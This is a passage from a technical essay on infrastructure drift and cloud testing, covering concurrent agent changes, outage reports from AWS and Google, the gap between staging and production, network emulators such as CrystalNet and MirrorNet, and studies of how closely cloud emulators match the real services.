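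Abuzakuk and colleagues study tools that return a wrong answer without reporting an error. In their example, an agent checks whether a server is working by calling a tool that looks up the server's address in a list and contacts that address. After a network change, the address belongs to a different device. That device replies, so the agent concludes that the server is working.

The RIVA system must check each property in two different ways before it reaches a conclusion. For a server, it might send a simple signal and a test message. One agent chooses what to verify and interprets the results, while another devises and runs the checks. Its developers argue that two different tools are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. This is reasonable if the tools get their information from different sources, but two tools that use the same outdated list would both contact the wrong device.

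The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, Microsoft's collection of simulated cloud incidents, and made one of the tools return empty results. The table shows the average share of tasks each system completed.

| System | All tools working | One faulty tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| RIVA with two checks | 43.8% | 50.0% |

RIVA did much better than the ordinary agent, but the results are weak evidence of how well it copes with wrong answers. The faulty tool hardly affected the ordinary agent's average, and RIVA was also well ahead when every tool worked. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of that lead to dividing the work between two agents. But RIVA still had two agents when they required only one check, and it did no better than the ordinary agent, so the second check probably matters more. Requiring three checks reduced the score to zero, because AIOpsLab did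 not offer enough different ways to check the same thing and RIVA kept looking until it ran out of steps.

Even at its best, RIVA failed about half of the tasks. It used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025 that is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The tasks are only indirect evidence about drift because they involved finding faults in running services, not comparing Terraform code with a cloud account.

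### Two agents and one virtual machine

Drift usually comes from changes that are already finished, but changes made at the same time can also interfere with each other, even if each would work alone. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on the same virtual machine. Agent A has to delete the machine permanently, while Agent B has to replace it by deleting it and creating a new one.

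If agent B deletes the machine first, A's deletion fails, but A keeps retrying and deletes the replacement once B creates it. If A deletes the machine first, B's deletion fails, but B sees that the machine is gone and creates the new one anyway. The order of the calls and retries determines whether the team ends up with a new machine or none. Neither agent can tell from the error messages that the other is working towards a conflicting goal.

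Separate tests of the two agents would not reveal the problem, and a joint test might show only one of the outcomes. If one change makes *m* API calls and another makes *n*, the number of possible orders is

(*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! × *n*!)

If two changes run at the same time and each makes ten calls in a fixed order, their calls can interleave in 184,756 different orders. Most of these orders probably give the same result, but a trial deployment tests only one.

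Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, which sits between the agents and the provider and coordinates the agents' API calls. It keeps a map of all the resources and how they depend on each other. Each agent session gets a view of this map with only its private resources and those that other sessions have explicitly shared with it. CloudWeaver checks every request against the session's view and then the full map before sending it to the provider.

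CloudWeaver uses hierarchical locks to stop conflicting changes from running at the same time. To create a virtual machine, a session takes an exclusive lock on the new machine and weaker locks on the subnet, network and region that contain it. The weaker locks let other sessions create machines in the same subnet but not delete the subnet, because deletion requires an exclusive lock on it.

Some changes conflict only because they use the same limited supply, such as the free addresses in a subnet or a provider's quota. CloudWeaver reserves capacity for these changes before sending the request, and blocks any request that would exceed the supply. When it holds back a request, it reports to the agent which resource is causing the conflict and what the other session is trying to do. In the example, agent A could learn that B is replacing the machine and stop retrying. Someone still has to decide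 whether the team should have a machine, since locks can't resolve that disagreement.

The only experiment so far does not include the two-agent example. It runs six Azure API calls from three sessions. Two of the sessions each add a different subnet to the same network, and Azure does not allow both additions at once. Running the calls one by one took 33.03 seconds. Running them in parallel wherever their known dependencies allowed took 18.33 seconds, but Azure rejected one of the subnets. CloudWeaver completed all six calls in 25.55 seconds by delaying only the conflicting one. This shows that the locks can work in a simple case, but the experiment did not test hundreds of agents or an engineer who bypasses CloudWeaver.

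### A stale plan at Amazon

In October 2025, a stale plan inside AWS started an outage that lasted more than 14 hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates names such as web addresses into the numerical addresses of machines.

AWS kept DynamoDB's DNS records up to date with two programs. The Planner regularly made a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. The Enactor applied the plans, and three copies of it ran independently so that the system could survive a failure. Shortly before midnight on 19 October, Pacific time, the following happened:

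1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and started applying it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner made many newer plans in the meantime, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
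4. The second Enactor began its usual clean-up of very old plans and deleted the one that the delayed Enactor had just put into use. DynamoDB's main address no longer led to any machine.

The deletion also left the system in a state that prevented the Enactors from applying any later plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the DNS records after about two and a half hours. By then the failure had spread to other services, and customers had trouble starting new virtual machines until the next afternoon.

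The check, the update and the clean-up each worked as AWS had designed them. A test of one Enactor would probably have passed, and so would a test of all three unless one stalled at the wrong moment. AWS could have prevented the overwrite by checking the plan's age again as part of each update. CloudWeaver also rechecks before making a change. It prepares the change using a snapshot of its map, then checks it against the current map. Terraform compares a saved plan with the latest record before applying it, but this does not protect against changes that bypass the record.

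AWS had written both programs and could test them freely, but it discovered this fault in production. It turned both off worldwide until it could fix the fault and add more safeguards.

### Replacing servers instead of changing them

Some teams avoid drift by never modifying a running server. To install an update, they build a new machine image (a template containing the operating system and software), start new servers from it and delete the old ones. Engineers call this immutable infrastructure. Its supporters could argue that drift results from a bad habit and that teams can simply stop changing things by hand.

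Replacing servers instead of modifying them mostly prevents drift. A manual change disappears at the next replacement, and every new server starts from an image that the team can test beforehand, much as it would test application code. But this works only if the old server holds nothing that the team needs to keep.

A database does hold such things, as in the encryption example. Networks are hard to replace because many other resources, often belonging to several teams, are attached to them. Identities, meaning the accounts and access policies that determine what a program may do, also outlast individual servers. If someone loosens a policy by hand, every new server that uses it gets the extra permissions too.

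Replacing servers instead of modifying them does not prevent conflicts between simultaneous changes either. In the example, agent B was replacing its virtual machine and still conflicted with agent A.

Replacing servers also depends on the provider being able to supply new ones. During the October 2025 AWS outage, existing virtual machines stayed healthy, but customers could not reliably start new ones. Redshift, an AWS service for analysing large amounts of data, automatically replaces a machine when its login credentials expire, so some Redshift clusters got stuck waiting for replacements and could not answer queries. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 the following morning, almost 14 hours after the main outage ended.

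## The gap between staging and production

Before changing a database or network that it cannot simply replace, a team can rehearse the change in staging. Staging is a model that should behave like production in the respects the team considers important. Rickard writes in *Why Do Configuration Changes Cause Outages?* that "all staging environments are wrong, but some are useful", adapting an old saying about models. A complete copy would cost about as much as production, hold customers' private data and need real users.

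### What "it worked in staging" assumes

Engineers often infer that a change will work in production because it worked in staging. This inference holds only under further assumptions, the first four of which correspond to terms in the formula *s′* = *P*(*d*, *s*, *e*, *t*).

1. The tool carries out the same actions in production as in staging (*d*).
2. Production starts in the same state as staging, in every respect that affects the result (*s*).
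3. Users, colleagues and outside companies do the same things to both systems (*e*).
4. The provider treats both accounts alike (*P* at time *t*).
5. Any fault becomes visible before the trial ends.

The formula gives only the state just after the change, so it does not cover the last assumption. Drift can break the first two assumptions because it changes both the starting state and the plan. Even without drift, staging and production differ in other ways.

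Some values must differ between staging and production, so the tool's actions differ too. Staging needs its own addresses, keys and machine sizes. For example, a trial that used the address of the shop's real database would write test orders into it. Teams usually keep these values in a separate settings file for each environment. If an engineer moves the orders database and mistypes its new address in the production file, every trial still passes because staging uses its own file. The shop then loses its connection to the database when the change goes live. These values may also be the only visible difference between the two systems, so a person or an AI agent can mistake production for a test system.

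The most obvious difference between the starting states of staging and production is the amount of data. To encrypt the orders database, an engineer has to make an encrypted copy of a snapshot while the shop accepts no orders. This might take a few minutes with two gigabytes of test data in staging, but with years of real orders in production, a copy started at night might run until the next afternoon.

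Production is also older than staging and has collected things that nobody thought to copy. Because of this, Microsoft lost 17 production databases in May 2023 in Azure DevOps, its online service for software teams. Microsoft had replaced some outdated software libraries, which meant rewriting many API calls. According to a Microsoft manager quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo*, one of the new calls, in a job that deletes old database snapshots, mistakenly deleted a whole database server instead.

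Microsoft had tried the new version in an internal environment, ring 0, before releasing it more widely. TuxCare's *Infrastructure as Code* explains that ring 0 had no snapshots because nobody needed any there, so the job never tried to delete one. In production, the job found old snapshots and deleted the servers. TechRadar's *Major Microsoft Azure outage was caused by a simple typo* reports that the resulting outage in southern Brazil lasted over ten hours.

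Permissions are also part of the starting state. Engineers often apply changes in staging with full rights, while a deployment program with narrower permissions applies them in production. If a change creates a database and then an access policy, but the program is only allowed to create databases, the change succeeds in staging and stops halfway in production.

In staging, engineers can test only the requests they think of. Google Cloud (2026) describes a February outage in which a configuration change to a safety filter for Google's Gemini AI models activated a code path that mishandled certain requests. The filter lost capacity, and customers received errors for almost two hours until engineers reversed the change. A staging test that didn't include any of those requests would have passed.

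Outside companies also treat staging and production differently. Suppose the shop's payment company accepts connections only from addresses on a list, but offers a test service that anyone can use. The shop installs a new network gateway, which changes the address its servers connect from. Payments still work in staging, which uses the test service, but fail in production because the new address isn't on the list.

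Sometimes a change does its harm outside the company's own network. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a change at the network company Cloudflare that accidentally withdrew some customers' routes, the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. In a test network with no outside connections, withdrawing a route cuts nobody off, so engineers would notice the fault only if they checked the routes directly.

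Even when staging and production accounts have the same limits, a change can fail only in production because production is closer to its limit. Suppose each account can run up to 100 servers, and staging runs 20 while production runs 95. A change that starts ten new servers before it deletes ten old ones works in staging, but in production the provider refuses to start the sixth new server.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

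The assumption that faults show up during the trial proved wrong at Google in 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, whose checkout had trouble on the day of the incident, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

Requests to Google's APIs pass through Service Control, a program that checks whether the customer has permission and is within its quotas. Each region runs its own copy of the program with its own database of policies. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copied any policy change to all these databases almost instantly. The outage developed as follows:

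1. On 29 May, Google added extra quota checks to Service Control and released the new version region by region. Nothing went wrong, because the faulty part of the code ran only for a kind of policy that did not exist yet.
2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields went into one of the regional databases.
3. Within seconds, the blank fields had reached every region.
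4. The new code had no instructions for handling blank fields, so Service Control crashed. When it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again. This happened in all regions at once.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The release included an off switch for the new checks, and they had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In some large ones, all the restarting copies of Service Control queried the policy database at once and overloaded it, and Google's region in Iowa took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. The outage also took down Google's public status page, so the first notice to customers appeared about an hour after the crashes began.

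The regional release was a sensible precaution, since a fault that crashed Service Control at startup would probably have stopped it in the first region. But the release tested the new code only with the policies that existed at the time. Two weeks later, the policy change supplied the missing condition, and Google sent that change to every region without staging it.

Google believes it would have caught the fault in staging if it had used a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for selected projects and regions. This is plausible only if someone had also tested a policy with blank fields in staging, since those fields made the code crash. Even without that test, Google could have used a flag to turn on the checks one region at a time, so a bad policy that arrived early in the rollout would have crashed fewer regions.

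### Copies that come close to production

Some operators have built test systems that avoid many of these differences. The best examples are copies of large networks.

Microsoft presented CrystalNet, an emulator of Azure's networks, in 2017. Microsoft's *Eliminating network downtime* explains that a second set of hardware would have been too expensive. CrystalNet instead runs the network devices' software in virtual machines and containers, connected and configured as in production. Engineers can also attach real devices.

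Azure's engineers used CrystalNet to rehearse a move to new regional backbones, the networks that connect data centres within a region. The move had to keep customers' traffic flowing. The rehearsals uncovered several bugs in the tools and scripts for the move. Microsoft reports that the move caused no incidents, not even from typing mistakes, which the engineers credited to their practice on the emulator. Microsoft has an interest in reporting success and gives no comparison with a similar move made without CrystalNet, but the rehearsals did catch bugs that would otherwise have gone into production.

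CrystalNet copied a network's devices and settings but not its traffic. This matters less inside a data centre, which usually has spare capacity, than in a network connecting distant data centres. In those connecting networks, a central program called a controller measures the traffic every few minutes and chooses its routes, so the same network can behave differently at noon and at midnight.

*MirrorNet* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy of the network that connects the data centres of Tencent, the Chinese internet company. MirrorNet runs the same controller as production, along with the router manufacturers' software and Tencent's configuration. It saves a snapshot every hour and records each change in between, so engineers can reconstruct the network as it was at any second.

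MirrorNet allowed Tencent to explain a failure that had puzzled its engineers. The capacity of a link between two sites had fallen from 1,000 to 500 gigabits per second, while the traffic assigned to it came to 600. The controller found no room for the excess on other links, so the network kept losing 100 gigabits per second. Nobody could reproduce the exact conditions afterwards. With MirrorNet, engineers recreated the network as it was just before the failure and broke the link again. Repeated runs showed that other links had had room for the excess. A programmer had changed the routing calculation to save memory, and the new version overwrote values it still needed.

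Engineers can also use MirrorNet to test changes before deployment. Tencent used to adjust the controller's thresholds through trials on the live network, and it took six rounds to find good values. In MirrorNet, engineers could find them offline and then update production once. With the better values, engineers found that 95% of the controller's earlier reroutings had been unnecessary, and each rerouting could interrupt traffic for about a tenth of a second. Tencent still tries new versions of the network on a limited scale before full deployment, and nearly all the versions engineers had first tested in MirrorNet passed that trial.

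MirrorNet does not carry traffic at production volume, because a virtual router can handle some megabits per second, while a single route in production may carry hundreds of gigabits. Instead, it gives the controller traffic measurements from production, and the controller makes its decisions from those. This can reveal a mistake in the routing calculation, but not a fault in a router's chips unless the fault also causes the controller to act.

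These copies work largely because they run the real software. Other tools predict a network's behaviour from a hand-written description of how routers work, and such descriptions are hard to keep complete. *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Batfish, the best-known of these tools, failed to read any of 1,500 router configurations from Google's production network, because all of them used features that its description lacked.

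A general description also misses the quirks of individual products. Krentsel and colleagues recall a router in Google's network that sent an unusual but valid message, which crashed the routing software on another manufacturer's router and caused a partial outage. An emulator that runs both manufacturers' software might reproduce the crash. All major router manufacturers now supply versions of their software that run on ordinary servers.

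Microsoft and Tencent also know the full configuration, because they operate the networks themselves. A cloud customer knows only its own part of it. The team that runs the shop can copy every setting of its orders database, but it doesn't have the programs Amazon uses to carry out the team's requests, or Amazon's settings for those programs. Emulators of cloud services have to imitate the programs without access to their code.

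Even an operator that has everything else it needs may lack the computing power and memory to run a full copy of its network. Xia, Li and colleagues, in *REAL*, consider ordinary emulation impractical for large networks for this reason. The operator can instead copy part of the network, but must then decide where the copy can safely end. Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues studied past incidents at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and found that this boundary is hard to identify.

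### Testing a program with production settings

Tests normally use default settings or values chosen for the test, so they can miss faults that appear only with other values. A team can remove this difference from production without building a second system by running the tests with the application's production settings.

*Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large amounts of data across many machines. By default, Hadoop does not check whether a caller has permission to use a function. When an operator turned this check on, Hadoop began to reject a command for refreshing its queue of requests, because the code for the check did not recognise the command. The new setting was valid, so a tool that looked only at settings would have accepted it. An existing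 test used the command, but it passed as long as the check was off.

The researchers converted existing tests to read their settings from a production configuration. But many tests are correct only for a particular value. For example, a test that expects exactly three copies of a file should not fail just because production keeps five. So they varied each setting to find the ones each test relied on, and left those out. They obtained 7,974 usable tests from five systems.

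These tests detected 62 of 64 real failures caused by configuration changes. The tests came from the versions in which the failures occurred, so operators could have caught those 62 before deployment. Converting the tests also uncovered 14 previously unknown bugs. The results come from mature systems with thousands of existing tests, so a young program with few tests would benefit much less.

Tests of this kind could show the shop that its program fails with production's time limits or security options, but not how the program handles ten years of orders. The shop also cannot use them on the database service, because Amazon does not give customers the service's code and tests.

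### Staged rollout as a test inside production

When no copy of production is close enough to the original, a team can test a change in production itself. In a staged rollout, the team applies the change to a small part of production, often called a canary, watches for errors and slow responses, and widens the change if nothing goes wrong.

A staged rollout tests a change with real data, traffic, permissions and outside connections, but exposes some users to any fault. The expected damage from a change is *p* × (1 − *q*) × *h*, where *p* is the chance that it has a fault, *q* is the chance of catching the fault before deployment, and *h* is the harm if the fault gets through. Rehearsing the change in staging raises *q*, while a staged rollout mainly lowers *h*.

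The first part is only a sample of production, though, and it may lack whatever triggers the fault. Suppose a change fails on ten of a company's 200 servers because they still have an old setting. If the team picks ten servers at random for the first stage, the probability that it picks none of the faulty ones is

(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (181/191) ≈ 0.59

The first stage would therefore miss the fault more often than not. The second stage might catch it, but by then the change would be on more servers.

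Teams also tend to deploy first to internal or unimportant systems, where a failure does little harm, but these are often newer and emptier than the rest. Ring 0 at Azure DevOps was a safe place to start, but it had no snapshots, so it could not be used to test the job that deleted them.

A change can also succeed in several stages of a rollout and then fail in the next. Tencent's network consists of parallel networks, or planes, so engineers can upgrade one at a time. Miao and colleagues describe a procedure for taking traffic off a plane before an upgrade. It worked on the first three planes, but when engineers used it on the fourth, the network lost 0.2% of its packets. Because of a configuration mistake, one router on that plane chose its routes by a different method from the others. Tencent now tests such procedures on emulated copies of all the planes first.

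A staged rollout also works only if the team can apply the change in parts. This is easiest with a fleet of similar servers. The team can update five of 200 servers, compare them with the other 195, and restore the old software on those five if they do worse. It can also send 1% of users to a new version of a service, or start with one region.

The shop has one orders database, and its storage is either encrypted or not, so engineers can't try encryption on a few users first. A blue/green deployment lets them inspect an encrypted copy containing real data before anyone depends on it, which is much better than testing in an empty account. But the switchover then moves all users to the copy at once.

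A team can isolate only some changes to a DNS zone, the set of records for a domain such as the shop's web address. It can safely add a record for a new test address, but the whole zone depends on one list of name servers, the machines that answer DNS lookups for it. If the team gets that list wrong, every address in the zone can stop working, and other networks may keep using the wrong list for hours after the team corrects it.

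Some settings apply only to a whole organisation, so they can't be tried on one part of it first. An example is the connection to the login system that all staff use. A mistake there can lock everyone out at once, including the people who would fix it. Other organisation-wide changes can be introduced gradually. A company that wants to forbid unencrypted databases in all its cloud accounts, for instance, can usually try the rule on one account first.

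How gradually a team can roll out a change depends partly on the system's design. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* describes a configuration system that over 99% of Meta's services use. The system can turn on a feature within seconds, but a change that triggers a bug can spread just as fast. Google likewise built its quota policies to reach all regions immediately. After the June 2025 outage, it promised to roll out such data in stages, with enough time to detect problems, even where the business would prefer instant updates.

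The shop could also split its orders into one database per country and encrypt Norway's first. It would then have to maintain several databases all year to make an occasional risky change safer.

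## Provider behaviour that cannot be reproduced locally

A staged rollout uses the real provider but puts some users at risk, so teams also want to find faults earlier, on their own machines. They can check their code against a list of the provider's rules or run it against an emulator. Whoever writes the rules or the emulator has to find out how the provider behaves, and providers publish only part of this information.

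### The semantic gap

Suppose an engineer writes Terraform code for a virtual machine on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The code puts the machine in West US and its network card, a separate resource, in East US. Both regions exist and every setting has the right type, so Terraform accepts the code. Azure rejects it during deployment because a virtual machine and its network card must be in the same region.

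Infrastructure code can follow every rule of the tool's language and still break rules that only the provider enforces. *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) calls this the semantic gap. Terraform's core works with any provider, so it contains no provider-specific rules. The plug-ins for individual providers contain some, but before deployment they can check only one setting at a time, not whether two resources are compatible.

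Some of a provider's rules are hard to guess. Azure's "Premium" storage accounts can't use one of Azure's strongest forms of replication, which copies data to other data centres and to a second region, because Azure designed Premium for speed. A virtual machine's system disk and data disk must have different names, even though Terraform treats them as different kinds of object.

The researchers generated about 500 programs that broke rules like these and ran Terraform's validation command on them. It reported errors in 12%, mostly for unrelated syntax problems, and identified a real rule violation in only 4%. In deployment trials, three-quarters of the failures came when Terraform sent Azure the request to create the resource, by which time other resources may already exist. Another 2.4% produced no error. For example, an Azure subnet can have only one route table, which is a list of where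 to send traffic. Code that attaches two tables can deploy without an error, but the subnet ends up with only one.

### Finding the rules by deploying

Qiu and colleagues built a tool called Zodiac to find Azure's rules automatically. It first looks for patterns in about 6,000 public Terraform projects, using 84 templates the researchers wrote, such as "if resource A is connected to resource B, a certain setting must be the same in both". Filling in that template with a virtual machine, a network card and the region gives the rule from the example.

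Many patterns in public code are only habits, so Zodiac filters them with two statistics. For a candidate rule "if *X*, then *Y*", these are

confidence = P(*Y* | *X*)

lift = P(*Y* | *X*) / P(*Y*)

Confidence is the share of cases with *X* that also have *Y*. Lift is that share divided by the share of all cases that have *Y*. If 95% of machines with a data disk have logging turned on, the confidence is high, but if 95% of all machines do, the lift is 1 and the disk makes no difference to logging. Zodiac also queries the language model GPT-4 for numbers that rarely appear in public code, such as how many network cards each size of machine can have.

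The search found about 9,800 candidate rules, and the two statistics eliminated around 5,600. Even a strong pattern shows only what engineers usually write, so Zodiac tests each remaining one on Azure. It takes a public project that follows the rule, removes everything the test doesn't need, and deploys it. Then it changes the project just enough to break the rule and deploys that version. If the first version works and the second fails, Zodiac accepts the rule.

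The second version must break only the rule under test. Suppose the candidate rule is that a network can have only one gateway. Adding a second gateway to the same subnet would also break the rule that allows only one gateway per subnet. Zodiac therefore has to add a new subnet whose addresses don't overlap with the old one's. A constraint solver finds such combinations.

The deployments took three days, at a cost of under a dollar per test, and left 539 rules. Further tests and a manual review showed that 29 of these were wrong. One of them required every virtual machine in a network to specify a source image. Azure lets customers attach an existing disk instead, but too few public projects do this for Zodiac to detect the option.

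Of the roughly 4,200 projects used for the deployments, 85 violated at least one of the other 510 rules. The researchers then searched GitHub for violations of just three rules and found more than 200 other faulty projects. Four examples in the official documentation for Terraform's Azure plug-in also broke the rules, and the plug-in's developers corrected those examples.

Once Zodiac has found a rule, anyone can check a configuration against it without deploying anything. But finding the rule takes real deployments, and Azure can change the rule later, so someone has to repeat the process from time to time. Zodiac also misses rules that differ between regions or accounts, such as quotas. It only looks for rules that make a deployment fail when broken, so it would not flag the encryption change.

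### How closely emulators match the cloud

Unlike a list of rules or a mock, an emulator remembers what the program has created and should behave like the service in any situation. To use one, an engineer usually only has to change the address the program connects to.

*Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* (Mazhar, Alam and colleagues, 2025) compares two popular emulators with the services they imitate. Azurite is Microsoft's own emulator of Azure's storage services. LocalStack, made by an independent company, imitates many AWS services. The paper covers two of these, the file storage service S3 and the database DynamoDB.

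The researchers used differential fuzzing, which means sending the same varied inputs to two systems and looking for differences. Their program began with ordinary requests and altered the values within the limits of the published specifications. It also learned which requests depend on others, since a program can't read a file before creating it. After each request, it compared the two systems' responses and key parts of their stored data. They ran it for more than ten hours on each emulator, until it stopped finding new differences.

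| Service | Emulator | APIs tested | APIs that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Blob (files) | Azurite | 72 | 31 (43%) |
| Azure Table (simple records) | Azurite | 15 | 1 (7%) |
| Azure Queue (messages) | Azurite | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| AWS S3 (files) | LocalStack | 97 | 33 (34%) |
| AWS DynamoDB (database) | LocalStack | 53 | 27 (51%) |
| Total | | 255 | 94 (37%) |

An API here means a single operation, such as deleting a file. The 94 operations showed 98 differences, which can mislead an engineer in different ways:

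- 35 could cause false passes, where the emulator accepts a request that the cloud rejects. Azurite, for instance, accepts a badly formed identifier for a lock on a file.
- 45 could cause false alarms, where the emulator rejects a request that the cloud accepts. LocalStack refused to create a DynamoDB backup because its developers had not written that feature.
- 18 produced misleading errors. If a program asks Azure for too many messages at once, Azure explains that the number must be between 1 and 32, while Azurite returns only "Bad Request".

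Seven differences did not show up in the responses. For example, when a program tries to restore a deleted container (a top-level folder in Azure Blob), Azure and Azurite both report success. Azure brings back the old container with its files, but Azurite creates a new, empty one. A team that tested its recovery procedure on Azurite would have to look inside the container to notice.

An operation counts towards the 37% if even one unusual input produces a different result, and many of the operations are rare, so the figure doesn't mean that emulators give wrong answers 37% of the time. But the emulators' developers had listed 37 of the 94 operations as fully supported, so an engineer can't avoid the problem by reading the list.

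Mazhar and colleagues ran the tests of ten open-source projects on both the emulators and the real services. Of the 893 tests that use cloud services, 100 gave different results, and 96 of those passed on the emulator but failed in the cloud. The 100 tests came from five projects, with 79 from Microsoft's DurableTask, a library for long-running tasks.

False alarms were therefore common among individual operations but rare in the projects' tests, probably because nine of the ten projects routinely test on emulators. Their developers would have noticed any test that failed on an emulator and repaired or removed it, but they had no reason to investigate a test that wrongly passed.

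### A deletion that takes time

One of the DurableTask tests deletes a container in Azure Blob and creates a new one with the same name.

| Request | Azurite | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the container | Deletes it, then replies | Replies at once and deletes it in the background |
| Create a container with the same name | Creates it | Refuses, because the deletion is still running |
| Result of the test | Pass | Fail |

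Azure doesn't guarantee when a deletion will finish, and a container with more files takes longer to delete. In the formula *s′* = *P*(*d*, *s*, *e*, *t*), the result depends on both the actual state *s* and the time *t*. Even a test on Azure itself could therefore give a misleading result. If the test container is nearly empty, the deletion might finish before the next request arrives, while the same program fails in production, where the container holds years of files.

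The remedy is to wait and retry until Azure accepts the request. Azurite never refuses the request, so tests on it never run the retry code. An emulator's developers could add an artificial delay, which would expose programs that do not wait at all, but nobody outside Azure could match that delay to the time a particular deletion will take in production.

### What better emulators could fix

Mazhar and colleagues traced each of the 98 differences to its cause. Mistakes or missing features caused 45 of them. Most of these were missing features, but the researchers also found ten bugs in the emulators and two in the cloud services. The emulators' developers soon fixed five of the ten.

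Another 32 differences came from incomplete specifications. Developers generate much of an emulator's code from the service's machine-readable specification, and Azure's specification for Blob states limits for only 63 of its 107 parameters. Some rules appear only in the written documentation. As a result, the emulators often accepted requests from callers who lacked the necessary permission, a serious gap for anyone testing access policies.

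The remaining 21 concerned behaviour that such specifications don't cover at all. The container deletion is one case. Another is deleting a setting that never existed, where LocalStack reports success but S3 reports an error.

Most of these differences would disappear if providers published complete specifications and emulator developers had enough time. Microsoft and Amazon have some reason to help, because good emulators make their services more attractive to programmers. But four obstacles would remain.

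Providers do not publish some of the behaviour that a local emulator would need to reproduce. For example, Azure refuses to add two subnets to the same network at once, even though the two requests look independent. According to Li and colleagues, Azure locks the whole network during each addition and rejects the second request with the error "AnotherOpInProgress". An emulator that completes each request immediately would never have an operation in progress, so it would accept both. Its developers could add the lock only after somebody had discovered it in the real cloud.

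Timing is even harder to reproduce locally, because it depends on the provider's machines and other customers' activity. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) tests a banking system on Moto, an AWS emulator, and warns that Moto doesn't reproduce the latency or request rate limits of AWS services.

An emulator's regular timing can also be an advantage. *Characterizing and Fixing Silent Data Loss in Spark-on-AWS-Lambda with Open Table Formats* (2026) studies what happens to data when a program stops partway through writing it. The researchers had to stop the program at exactly the same moment in many runs, and they chose LocalStack because real AWS's varying delays would have made that impossible. An emulator is suited to testing whether a fault can happen, but it can't show how often the fault would happen in production.

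Eventual consistency is another provider behaviour that cannot be reproduced locally. Cloud providers keep copies of the same information on many machines, and may confirm a change before it has reached every copy. Until the change reaches them all, a program can get the old value or the new one, depending on which copy it reads. If nobody makes further changes, the copies eventually agree.

This is probably why new permissions took up to two minutes to work in Atlassian's tests. It can also make a program act on old information. A program that creates a server and then asks for a list of servers may not find the new one, conclude that the creation failed, and create another. An emulator can replace a service that runs on many machines with a single table in one computer's memory, where every read returns the latest value. Mazhar and colleagues left consistency between copies out of their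 comparison because nobody expects a local emulator to reproduce it, so the 37% includes none of these differences.

Finally, the provider can change its services after the emulator's developers have copied them. LocalStack's developers run a weekly automatic check for changes to AWS's published specifications. The check catches a new parameter but would miss a change in behaviour that doesn't alter the specification.

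### Hybrid testing

Mazhar and colleagues suggest using emulators only where they are reliable. Their tool, ET, first runs every test on the emulator and records its requests. It then decides which tests to repeat in the real cloud, in one of three ways:

- With a list of operations known to differ, ET repeats any test that uses one of them.
- Without such a list, ET keeps a record of request sequences for which the emulator and the cloud gave the same result. It repeats a test only if its sequence is not in the record.
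- ET can combine the two, repeating a test only if it uses an operation on the list and its sequence is new.

The record covers whole sequences of requests because a single request may be harmless on its own. For example, creating a container works the same way in Azurite and Azure, except just after a deletion.

The evaluation of ET covered five versions each of five projects. The table shows the share of requests to the real cloud that ET avoided, compared with running every test there.

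| Project | Requests per full run | List | Record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orleans | 117,905 | 29.4% | 0.4% | 29.6% |
| DurableTask | 79,654 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IdentityAzureTable | 9,860 | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Insights | 5,249 | 4.3% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Streamstone | 590 | 0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

The benefit varied widely. Over all five projects, the combined method avoided only about 22% of the requests, because it avoided none for DurableTask and less than a third for Orleans, by far the two largest projects. Long tests often send their requests in a slightly different order each time, so ET rarely recognises the sequence. The researchers expect the record to help more as it grows.

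ET's record is also reliable only if the cloud still responds as it did before. The experiment used the same versions of Azurite and Azure throughout, so it did not test what happens when Azure changes. A team that used ET for months would still have to repeat some of the recorded tests in the cloud.

### Learning an emulator from documentation

Hand-written emulators cover only part of the cloud. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Moto, an AWS emulator, supported 68% of the operations for DynamoDB, 31% for EC2 (virtual machines and networks) and 11% for Network Firewall (traffic filtering). With Moto, a program could create a firewall but not delete it. Because AWS has more than 240 services and keeps adding to them, the paper proposes having a language model write emulators from the provider's documentation.

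Simply asking a model for the code gives poor results, so their system makes it describe each resource as a state machine first. A state machine lists the facts that the emulator must remember about a resource and the operations that can change them. A simplified version of their example, a public internet address, looks like this:

```
public address
    remembers: region, attached network card

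    create(region):  remember the region
    attach(card):    require that the card is in the same region
                     remember the card
    destroy():       require that no card is attached
```

The system first sorts the documentation by resource, since the EC2 manual alone has over 4,000 pages. A language model then writes the state machines, and fixed checks reject obvious mistakes, such as a read operation that changes data. Finally, in a stage called alignment, the system runs the same series of requests on the emulator and in the real cloud. If the results differ, the model looks for the cause and corrects the emulator.

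The prototype covered all EC2 and DynamoDB operations and all 45 Network Firewall operations. Project Vera's *No More Manual Mocks* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives LocalStack's coverage of Network Firewall as 11%. According to the original paper, 11% is Moto's coverage, and LocalStack, which builds on Moto, does not emulate Network Firewall at all.

### Coverage and fidelity

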